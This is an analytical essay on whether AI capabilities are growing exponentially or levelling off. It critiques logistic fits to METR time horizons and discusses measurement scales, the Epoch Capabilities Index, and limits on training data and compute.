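Ge and colleagues fitted a single logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They chose the curve's three parameters to minimise the squared error in the horizon. The curve's midpoint is in June 2025, so the most recent models lie on its steep, nearly straight part.

They do not report the ceiling, but the midpoint, which is half as high, gives a good idea of it. METR put GPT-5, released two months after the June midpoint, at 2 hours 17 minutes. The curve must have been somewhat lower in June, at a little over 100 minutes, which puts the ceiling at about three and a half hours. A curve with a ceiling of 205 minutes and a width of four months gives an error very close to the published one.

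Their second model divides capability into two parts:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Here b is the capability of the base language model and r is the quality of its reasoning. Each rises from 0 to 1 along its own logistic curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their scale. The reasoning term applies only to models trained to work through a problem in steps before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Jin and colleagues add their waves, whereas Ge and colleagues multiply one wave by another, arguing that reasoning is useless without a strong base model but makes a strong one much more capable.

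The fitted midpoints are 21 November 2024 for the base and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, larger models and more data drove growth until they became too expensive, after which reasoning drove it. When reasoning levels off too, progress will stall unless there is another breakthrough of similar size. Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the technology to judge how likely that is.

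They also tried exponentials and splines, which are flexible curves joined from short polynomial pieces, for b and r. The next table gives their errors for all five curves. The errors are evidently in squared minutes, so the square root of each is the typical miss in minutes.

| Curve | What the fit optimised | Mean squared error | Typical miss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | Error in minutes | 27.37 | 5 |
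| Base and reasoning, logistic | Likelihood of the task results | 203.69 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | Error in the logarithm | 339.93 | 18 |
| Base and reasoning, spline | Likelihood of the task results | 511.80 | 23 |
| Base and reasoning, exponential | Likelihood of the task results | 2,874.67 | 54 |

The single logistic has by far the best score in the table, but it is also the only curve fitted to minimise that score. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing curves fitted in such different ways is not fair, and that the comparison with METR's exponential "is not rigorous" because their two-part model has more parameters. They also scored every curve on the data used to fit it.

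The last row shows how much the fitting method matters. The two-part exponential becomes an ordinary exponential when γ₂ is close to zero, so it could have matched METR's curve if Ge and colleagues had fitted it by the same rule. Instead, its error is more than eight times as large as METR's, and because both curves are exponentials, that gap cannot be evidence against exponential growth.

### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

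METR's fit gives a 10% miss the same weight for every model, while squared error in minutes gives more weight to misses on models with longer horizons. A 10% miss is 0.2 seconds for GPT-2 and about 16 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon METR put at 2 hours 42 minutes. Once squared, the second miss counts about 24 million times as much as the first. The few latest models therefore determine the fit, and the curve can be almost arbitrarily wrong about the early ones.

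The approximate curve above, with its ceiling of 205 minutes, shows the effect.

| Model | Release | Measured horizon | Curve | Squared error (minutes²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | 0.00007 seconds | 0.001 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 15 seconds | 14 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 minutes | 128 minutes | 88 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 162 minutes | 163 minutes | 1 |

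The curve is too low by a factor of more than 20,000 for GPT-2 and by only 7% for GPT-5, but GPT-5 adds far more to the total error because the fit uses absolute errors. If errors were measured in logarithms, GPT-2 would dominate the total and this curve would fit very poorly. A curve that has to follow six years of steady percentage growth puts any midpoint far in the future, which is probably why METR and Ge and colleagues drew opposite conclusions from nearly the same data.

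Neither choice is wrong in itself. Someone who wants to know how many hours of work a model can take over may care most about the recent, large values. But both curves should then be fitted the same way. When an exponential is fitted to the same 15 models by squared error in minutes, its error is roughly 90 instead of 340. The logistic still fits better, with an error of 27, but it has one extra parameter. The typical miss is about 5 minutes for the logistic and 9 or 10 for the exponential, a small difference when the uncertainty in a single recent horizon is measured in hours.

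The record up to November 2025 was compatible with a bend in the curve, and slightly favoured one if judged only in minutes. That evidence came from about five models in a single year.

### What the theorem proves

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about products of S-curves. They take k logistic curves with ceilings of 1 and midpoints spaced evenly, α apart, with α at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

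Before time 0 the product grows like exp(kx), to within a factor of 5. Between the first and last midpoints, it grows roughly like

exp(−(α/2) · (k − x/α)²)

After the last midpoint, it stays between 1/4 and 1. Staggered S-curves can thus produce a long rise that looks exponential and then stops.

The rise is not truly exponential, however. Each factor grows at a rate of 1 − σ, the share of its ceiling it has not yet reached, and the product's growth rate is the sum of these shares. Every share falls over time, so the product always slows on a logarithmic scale. With two curves and a spacing of 4, the growth rate is 1.98 at time 0, 1.48 at the first midpoint, 0.52 at the second and 0.02 one spacing later. A plain product of S-curves therefore cannot explain why horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before.

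The model that Ge and colleagues fitted is different, because its second factor is 1 + γ₂r and not r. That factor stays near 1 until reasoning begins to matter, so it contributes almost no growth at first. If the reasoning curve has width W, the factor grows at the rate

γ₂ · r · (1 − r) / (W · (1 + γ₂ · r))

This is close to zero when r is near 0 or 1, and peaks in between. While it is rising, it can more than offset the slowing base. Suppose the base has its midpoint in year 0 and a width of one year, while reasoning has its midpoint in year 2, a width of half a year and γ₂ = 8.

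| Year | Growth from base | Growth from reasoning | Total | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 9 months |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 11 months |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 1.13 | 7 months |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 9 months |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 32 months |

Growth slows, speeds up and then almost stops. The theorem does not cover this case, but the final plateau still follows from the assumption that both parts have ceilings. The example also shows why faster growth since 2024 does not refute the two-part model. Percentage growth from reasoning is fastest before the midpoint of the reasoning curve (about half a year before it in this example), so the model implies an acceleration shortly before a plateau.

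The theorem gives no reason to expect the list of factors to end. If researchers keep adding new ones, growth continues, and the horizon data don't show how many there will be.

### The forecasts and later models

METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its tracker in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint. On the task suite Ge and colleagues used, the model's time horizon was about 4.8 hours, already above the ceiling of their single logistic curve. The estimate was very uncertain, so this result alone could have been a fluke, but later models had even longer horizons.

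Comparing those models with the curve takes some care because METR changed its tasks. In January 2026 it moved to a suite of 228 tasks, described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026). The change raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and for Opus 4.5 by 11%, and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. It also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had also affected its measurements.

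A logistic curve can at most double after its midpoint, so results on the new suite can be used to test whether the midpoint was in June 2025 without refitting the curve. GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 was about 3.5 hours on that suite. If the midpoint was in June, the curve was below 3.5 hours then, and no later model should be far above 7 hours.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon, hours (95% interval) | 80% horizon, minutes (95% interval) |
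|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 (2.7–10.4) | 49 (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 (3.3–13.6) | 66 (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 (5.3–60.6) | 70 (27–170) |

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports these values from METR's data file. The central estimate for Opus 4.6 is far above 7 hours, though its interval extends below that. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The horizon rose by about 8.5 hours in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, more than twice the entire rise from GPT-2 to GPT-5, which cannot happen on a logistic curve past its midpoint.

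The evidence from the 80% horizon is less clear. If GPT-5's 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon, it was between 35 and 53 minutes. If that was the midpoint, the ceiling would be twice as high, at 70 to 106 minutes, and Opus 4.6, at 70 minutes, does not exceed it. Opus 4.6 also hardly improved on GPT-5.2 by this measure, although its 50% horizon was twice as long as GPT-5.2's. Up to February 2026, the evidence against a midpoint in mid-2025 came mostly from tasks that models complete about half the time. Those gains may be less useful than they look, because few people would give a model a day's work if it had a 50% chance of failing.

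The two-part model is harder to test. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so results for models from the spring cannot distinguish the two. Both projections appear to have been too low, whereas Ge and colleagues suspected that METR's exponential was too high. Starting from 3.5 hours for GPT-5, a doubling time of 207 days gives about 6.5 hours in February 2026, roughly half the estimate for Opus 4.6.

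### Whether it was meant as a forecast

Scott Alexander criticised the curve from Ge and colleagues at Wharton in Astral Codex Ten. Part of his objection is that people who predict a plateau bear the burden of proof, and should either model the causes of progress, such as data-centre growth and better algorithms, or accept Lindy's law. The two-part model offers some explanation by identifying reasoning as the latest source of growth. But it includes no estimate of computing power, data or research effort, and its ceilings come entirely from the shape of the curves.

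Ge and colleagues say their goal was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", not to produce a rigorous forecast, and they call continuing exponential improvement plausible. Their argument still holds after the failure of one curve, because they showed that a short record can support an exponential and an S-curve about equally well.

But they also make the stronger claims that the data do not support exponential growth even over shorter periods, and that the midpoint has already passed. Later data count against both claims. The version for ICML, a leading machine learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026). Its abstract repeats both claims alongside the more modest aim, and calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The single logistic fails one such evaluation, the test against later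 models.

### How far the measurements can be trusted

METR warns on its tracker that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating a 50% horizon requires enough tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon, and the suite has few long ones. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. When a model succeeds at most of the available tasks, METR has to extrapolate the fitted curve beyond the data, which is why the upper end of Opus 4.6's interval is 60.6 hours. Above 16 hours, a slowdown would be as hard to detect as continued growth.

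The growth rate is better established than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including people's failed attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, would shift all horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. This would hardly affect the test above, because GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 would shift together. An error that grows with task length could affect it, for instance if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

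Using the 26 models in METR's results file, Dror Poleg reports doubling times of about 188 days over the whole record and 129 days since 2023. Growth has therefore sped up, whereas a logistic curve would require it to slow down.

Equal steps in the horizon are not necessarily equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used the results of the 26 models to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks is for AI, and compared these estimates with the human times. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but elsewhere it rises almost steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

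Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and their result makes a midpoint in 2025 look less likely. Frontier models took from early 2023 to about the end of 2024 to cover the easier tenfold increase, but covered the harder one in about a year.

### Results since October 2026

METR published new capability results in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on public models, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities continued to grow exponentially. This is evidence against the plateau that the two-part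 model projects for the second half of 2026, at least on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on such tasks may be early on a separate curve, or performance may be hard to improve with current training methods. One round of results is not enough to tell which.

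Earlier in November, METR had examined progress inside Anthropic. *The Indian Express* quotes the main result in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Since October 2025, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The index is not a time horizon, so this does not directly test the fits by Ge and colleagues, but the supposed midpoint is hard to reconcile with an acceleration that began four months after it.

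The result depends partly on models the public cannot use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) concedes that results from public models alone could be read as a single jump, at Claude Mythos, in otherwise unchanged growth. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

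Evidence from everyday work points towards slower growth. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research tasks than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. He also writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations imply. Four months is too short a period to locate a midpoint, and staff may give better models harder work, which would hold down the measured success rate. But Naam's comparison is consistent with the weak rise in METR's own 80% horizons up to February, and both leave open the possibility that horizons at 80% success are following a slower curve than horizons at 50%.

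## Does the shape depend on how capability is measured?

The shape of the curve and the date of any midpoint depend heavily on the scale. Papers and AI systems can be counted, so it makes sense to ask in which year their number grew fastest, but capability has no agreed unit. Ge and colleagues, for example, place the midpoint in June 2025, but that date applies only to time horizons measured in minutes. The same curve has no inflection point on a logarithmic axis, because its percentage growth falls throughout.

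### One series on three scales

Suppose a company releases a model every six months and gives each one the same test. The table shows seven invented scores as the share of right answers (p), the odds and the log-odds. The odds are p divided by the share of wrong answers, or p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Model | Score | Gain (points) | Log-odds | Gain | Odds | Gain |
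|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | | −2.94 | | 0.05 | |
| B | 12% | 7 | −1.99 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| C | 27% | 15 | −0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| D | 50% | 23 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| E | 73% | 23 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.70 | 1.70 |
| F | 88% | 15 | 1.99 | 1.00 | 7.33 | 4.63 |
| G | 95% | 7 | 2.94 | 0.95 | 19.00 | 11.67 |

The percentages follow an S-curve with its midpoint at model D. The log-odds follow an almost straight line. The odds, which are the exponential of the log-odds, rise roughly exponentially, with more than half of the total rise in the last step. An observer could therefore use the same seven tests to report that progress was fastest around D, that it was steady, or that it was still speeding up at the end.

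This happens whenever one measure is a curved function of another. If y = f(x), then

y″ = f″(x) · (x′)² + f′(x) · x″

where the primes on x and y stand for rates of change over time. An inflection point is a date at which the second derivative changes sign. If x rises steadily, x″ is zero, but y still bends wherever f bends.

Changing the scale does not affect the ranking of models or whether progress has stopped, as long as a higher value always means a better model. If new models stop improving, the rate of improvement is zero on every such scale. People can therefore check whether AI has stopped improving without agreeing on a scale, but a claim that progress has passed its peak speed means little unless the scale is specified.

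### Why scores on a fixed test flatten

No model can answer more than 100% of the questions, so scores on a fixed test have to level off. Suppose capability, C, rises by g units a year, and the share of right answers is σ(α(C − D)), where D is the test's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is the logistic function. The score then follows a logistic curve over time, with a width of 1/(αg) years and a midpoint at the date when C equals D. A harder test has a later midpoint, even though capability rises at the same rate throughout.

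The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* overlooks this. It criticises Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, for drawing exponential curves through percentage scores. That criticism is sound, because the curve for GDPval, a test of professional work, would have passed 100% in about April 2026. But the post also treats the flattening of scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, as evidence that AI is slowing. Those scores had reached about 94%, so they had to flatten however fast AI was improving. The post also counts the 12-point gain on GDPval from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 as a sign of slowing, but that gain, from 71% to 83%, cut failures by about two-fifths.

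A test is most informative when models get about half of it right. Its sensitivity to a small gain in capability is αp(1 − p), where p is the score, so it is about ten times as sensitive at 50% as at 97.6%. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that, for a fixed number of questions, making them similar in difficulty gives a precise reading over a narrow range of capability, while varying their difficulty gives a noisier reading over a wider range. Neither design helps once models can answer nearly every question.

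Two of the hardest tests of 2025 reached that stage in little more than a year.

| Test | Early best score | Later best score | Time between | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles with coloured grids) | 3.0%, May 2025 | 95.0%, September 2026 | 16 months | 6.4 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months | 6.6 |

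Neither comparison is exact. The 95.0% comes from OpenAI's own results table, so the test conditions may differ from the earlier ones. The first FrontierMath score covers the original 50 problems, and the second covers a corrected set of 43. Some of that rise may come from the corrections, since errors in an answer key can cause correct answers to be marked wrong. Differences in spending also affect comparisons. The *Large language models* post reports that on another set of puzzles, GPT-5.4 at its highest setting cost $8.08 per attempt, while the lower-scoring Gemini 3 Pro cost $1.27.

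If the log-odds rose steadily between the two dates, both tests had their midpoints in early 2026. The midpoint of an S-curve fitted to these scores would only show when models reached the difficulty that the designers had chosen, not when AI progress was fastest. The scores also cannot show what happens next, because a model no better than today's and one far beyond it would both get close to 100%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the general problem that AI is improving faster than the evaluations meant to measure it.

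### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins tests together

A longer record requires tests of different difficulty on a common scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides one, using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out. It resembles item response theory, a family of methods that exam designers use to estimate the ability of candidates and the difficulty of questions together. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

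score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b its slope. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%.

The comparison is possible because some models have taken more than one test. Suppose model A scores 73% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one, and both tests have a slope of 1. A is then 1 unit above the easy test and 1 unit below the hard one, so the tests are 2 units apart. If model B has taken only the hard test and scores 73%, it is 1 unit above that test and 2 units above A. That puts B 3 units above the easy test, so it should score about 95% there.

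Ho and colleagues used least squares to find the model capabilities, benchmark difficulties and benchmark slopes that best matched 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Shifting or stretching the whole scale doesn't change any predicted score, so they fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index is rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which makes one original unit worth about 24 points. The fit doesn't use release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

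| Frontier model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

These values come from Epoch AI's analysis of data from 1 September 2026, which finds that the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, tested for a single break in the trend and found one in April 2024, when growth rose by roughly 90%, from about 8 points a year to about 15.

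The evidence for that break is good but not conclusive. Ho and colleagues also found it, with growth rising by a factor of 1.95. But when they ran their method on simulated histories with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. New tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning also appeared at about the same time as the reasoning models, and may have tilted the index towards what those models do best. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster growth on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted its results best, but only about a year of them come from before reasoning models, so a break could easily be missed.

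### What a straight line shows about a midpoint

The index has risen almost linearly since late 2024. It gained 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. A straight line that Epoch AI fitted to models released up to June 2026 gives 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra, released that day, scored 167, which is within that interval and amounts to a gain of almost 16 points a year since GPT-5.

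The dividing date affects the measured rates, but neither split shows a slowdown. Splitting the record at October 2025 gives gains of about 13 points a year before that date and 18 after, because GPT-5 Pro hardly improved on GPT-5.

A straight line could still be the middle of an S-curve, because a logistic curve is almost straight around its midpoint. If the index followed an S-curve and its growth peaked at 15 points a year in mid-2024, its growth rate two years later would depend on the curve's width.

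| Width | Growth in mid-2026 (points a year) |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 |
| 2 years | 12 |
| 4.33 years | 14 |

The first curve doesn't fit the record, and the second is doubtful. The third is as wide as the curve Jin and colleagues found for notable AI systems, and it can't yet be distinguished from a straight line. If capability on this scale followed their curve, growth would still be about 10 points a year at the start of 2030. The index is therefore inconsistent with a sharp peak in 2024 but not with a broad one. A straight line would have produced the same record, so the index isn't evidence for a peak.

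The line is stronger evidence against a recent midpoint in time horizons. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's measurements and found

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85. A steady rise in C therefore corresponds to an exponential rise in the horizon, and at 0.55 units a year, their estimate for the whole record, the horizon doubles about every four months. If the horizon followed a logistic curve instead, its percentage growth would have halved by the midpoint, and the slope of the index would have halved with it. That has not happened, though the argument assumes that the relation between the two measures still holds for newer models.

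### Is any scale the right one?

Capability has no physical unit that would make equal intervals meaningful. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. This assumes that scores follow a logistic curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted about as well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the logistic curve. On the straight line, going from 50% to 73% takes as much capability as going from 73% to 96%. On the logistic curve, the second step takes more than twice as much. The data hardly favour either version, so the spacing of models on the index depends partly on which one is chosen.

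The scale's zero point is also arbitrary, so statements such as "twice as capable" have no meaning on it. GPT-5 scores 19% higher than GPT-4 on the published index and 66% higher in the original units, although the underlying scores are the same.

The choice of tests seems to matter less for the overall trend. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the model 100 times, the median growth was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as their main estimate of 0.55. But a single number doesn't show how models differ across types of task. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, so a shift towards coding tests would raise their index values.

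The gaps between models change even more from one measure to another. METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than double that for Opus 4.5, so measured in hours, the step between them was larger than all earlier progress combined. On the ECI, the same step was 5 points, about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 ranks higher on both measures, but the step is enormous on one and ordinary on the other, and further tests of the two models couldn't settle which description is right.

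Defenders of the time horizon can reply that hours of human work have a practical meaning that index points lack. Zero hours means no work, eight hours is twice four, and employers pay by the hour. Someone who wants to know when a model could take over a week-long project needs an answer in hours, and a plateau at ten hours would matter to them regardless of the trend in log-odds. This is a good reason to prefer hours for that question, and it makes it meaningful to locate the curve's midpoint in hours.

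It is a weaker reason to treat hours as a measure of capability in general. The time people need may grow exponentially with difficulty, so exponential growth in the horizon could reflect steady growth in skill. Doubling the horizon also doesn't necessarily double the benefit. On a 40-hour project, a model with a four-hour horizon needs about half as many handovers as one with a two-hour horizon, but a person has to check twice as much work at each one. The link between human time and difficulty for AI can also be weak outside software. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found a low correlation between the two for video understanding, and that another group found that human time poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

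### METR's data as a scale of difficulty

In their reanalysis, posted in October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested how well human time works as a scale within METR's own tasks. METR's method assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve, f, that can bend but never fall:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

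Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time, α is the ability of the AI model, and β is a slope that all the models share. At the 50% horizon, h, the right-hand side is zero, so f(log₂ h) = α/β. It follows that

growth rate of log₂ h = (growth rate of α/β) / (slope of f)

The slope of f therefore affects how fast the horizon seems to grow. Where f is only a quarter as steep as usual, the horizon doubles four times as fast for the same progress in ability. Nguyen and Fithian therefore regard gains between 2 and 30 minutes as comparatively easy, because f is almost flat in that range.

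To check that the curve was a real improvement, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. The curve did better than a straight-line model that METR had also tried on all 12 measures of the predictions. So did a fuller version of the curve, which gives each task its own difficulty and allows for repeated attempts tending to end the same way. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

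The gains came mostly from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For most individual models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for the curve comes from the combined results.

Nguyen and Fithian then plotted the abilities, α, directly. After rescaling, the abilities almost matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996), and matched them more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's logarithmic chart is therefore a good chart of ability, even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate. The chart's regular trend cannot come from the release dates, because neither METR nor Nguyen and Fithian used them to estimate the horizons.

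The reanalysis assumes that the tasks represent real work and that the human times are sound. METR had no valid human measurement for 29% of the tasks and used expert estimates instead. The longest tasks also take humans about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for f to stay nearly straight beyond that. If f is flat for longer tasks, a small gain in ability could raise horizons sharply, and if it is steep, horizons could seem to level off while ability kept rising at the same rate. A bend in METR's chart at those lengths would be evidence of a midpoint in ability only if f had stayed straight.

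## Are data, computing power or returns to scale running out?

Limits on data, computing power and returns to scale had not clearly halted AI progress by late 2026. But good public text is getting scarce, and each further gain of the same size takes several times as much computing power as the last. Fitting a curve to past growth does not identify what would cause a plateau.

### The supply of public text

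Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, a piece of text that averages about 0.8 of an English word. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated how many tokens people have put on the public web and when developers would use them all. The figures below come from the paper's 2024 revision.

Villalobos and colleagues started with Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. A page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about 4 bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number raised the median to 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text is too poor to use, but they judged that developers could train on 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. A model can also learn from the same text more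 than once, which they treated as multiplying the stock by three to five. Epoch AI's summary, also titled *Will we run out of data?*, puts the resulting effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

In 2024 the largest training datasets held about 10 trillion tokens, and they had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the number of years until a dataset uses the whole stock, S, is

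n = ln(S / 10 trillion) / ln 2.4

For a stock of 300 trillion tokens, n is 3.9 years, which gives a date of 2028. The full model, which allows for slower growth in computing power, gives the same median date, with a range of 2026 to 2032. A stock ten times as large would delay the date by only 2.6 years. Developers often train a model on more text than is optimal for its size, because a smaller model is cheaper to run, and this could bring the date forward by a year.

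The forecast has changed before. The original version of the paper forecast that high-quality text would run out before 2026. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train models at least as well as curated collections such as books, which made the usable stock much larger.

Datasets seem to have grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens, while the trend implies about 58 trillion for 2026. Alibaba had already used about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in spring 2025. Slower growth delays the point at which text runs out, but it may also mean that good text is already hard to find. The leading American laboratories rarely disclose how much text they use, so two Chinese datasets are weak evidence about the whole field.

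### Substitutes for new text

Elon Musk has claimed that AI training has exhausted all human data, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes this, pointing out that almost all models have learned from the public web. A great deal of text is private. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, but using all of it would delay the data shortage by only about a year and a half. Using it would also seriously violate privacy, and rival companies hold different parts of the text.

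Training on the same text repeatedly helps up to a point. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites experiments in which up to four passes over the same text worked almost as well as training on new text. Repetition remained useful up to about 16 passes, and the gains ended at about 40. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found that further repetition eventually does harm, and that developers should then use their computing power for a larger model.

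Better training methods can also get more from the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note that each year web text grows by 3% while the computing spent on learning from it grows fourfold. They trained models on only 200 million tokens, with as much computing as they could use. With standard methods, too many passes over the text or too large a model led to overfitting, where models memorised the training text and got worse at predicting new text. They then penalised large internal weights up to about 30 times as strongly as usual and averaged the outputs of several separately trained models. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the result.

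If datasets keep growing at their historical rate, a saving of that size would postpone the shortage by 1.9 years. Kim and colleagues expect the saving to hold at larger scales, but this is a long extrapolation, because DeepSeek's corpus is 160,000 times as large as their test set.

Models can also write their own training data. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues expect to find about as many in the high-quality part of Common Crawl, the largest open archive of web pages. But models that learn repeatedly from the output of other models can lose the rarer features of human writing and produce more uniform text. Mixing in human text reduces this problem.

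Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct answers. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games this way by playing against itself, without data from human games. Mathematics and programming offer an almost unlimited supply of checkable problems, but history and management do not. A shortage of text is therefore more likely to make some abilities level off than all of them. This fits METR's results from November 2026, in which models did well on checkable tasks and poorly on judgement.

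### Growth in training compute

The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. But in July 2026 the largest run Epoch knew of was still Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. xAI had released Grok 4 a year earlier, so on the trend the largest run should have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations by then. Some companies may have done larger runs without disclosing them.

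GPT-5 is the best-known sign of a limit. Each earlier whole-numbered GPT had used about 100 times as much computing power as the last. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, continuing that pattern would have taken about 10²⁷ operations for GPT-5's pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from text. Instead, GPT-5 probably used less computing power in training than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. GPT-4.5 had disappointed. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Many people concluded that making models larger no longer worked.

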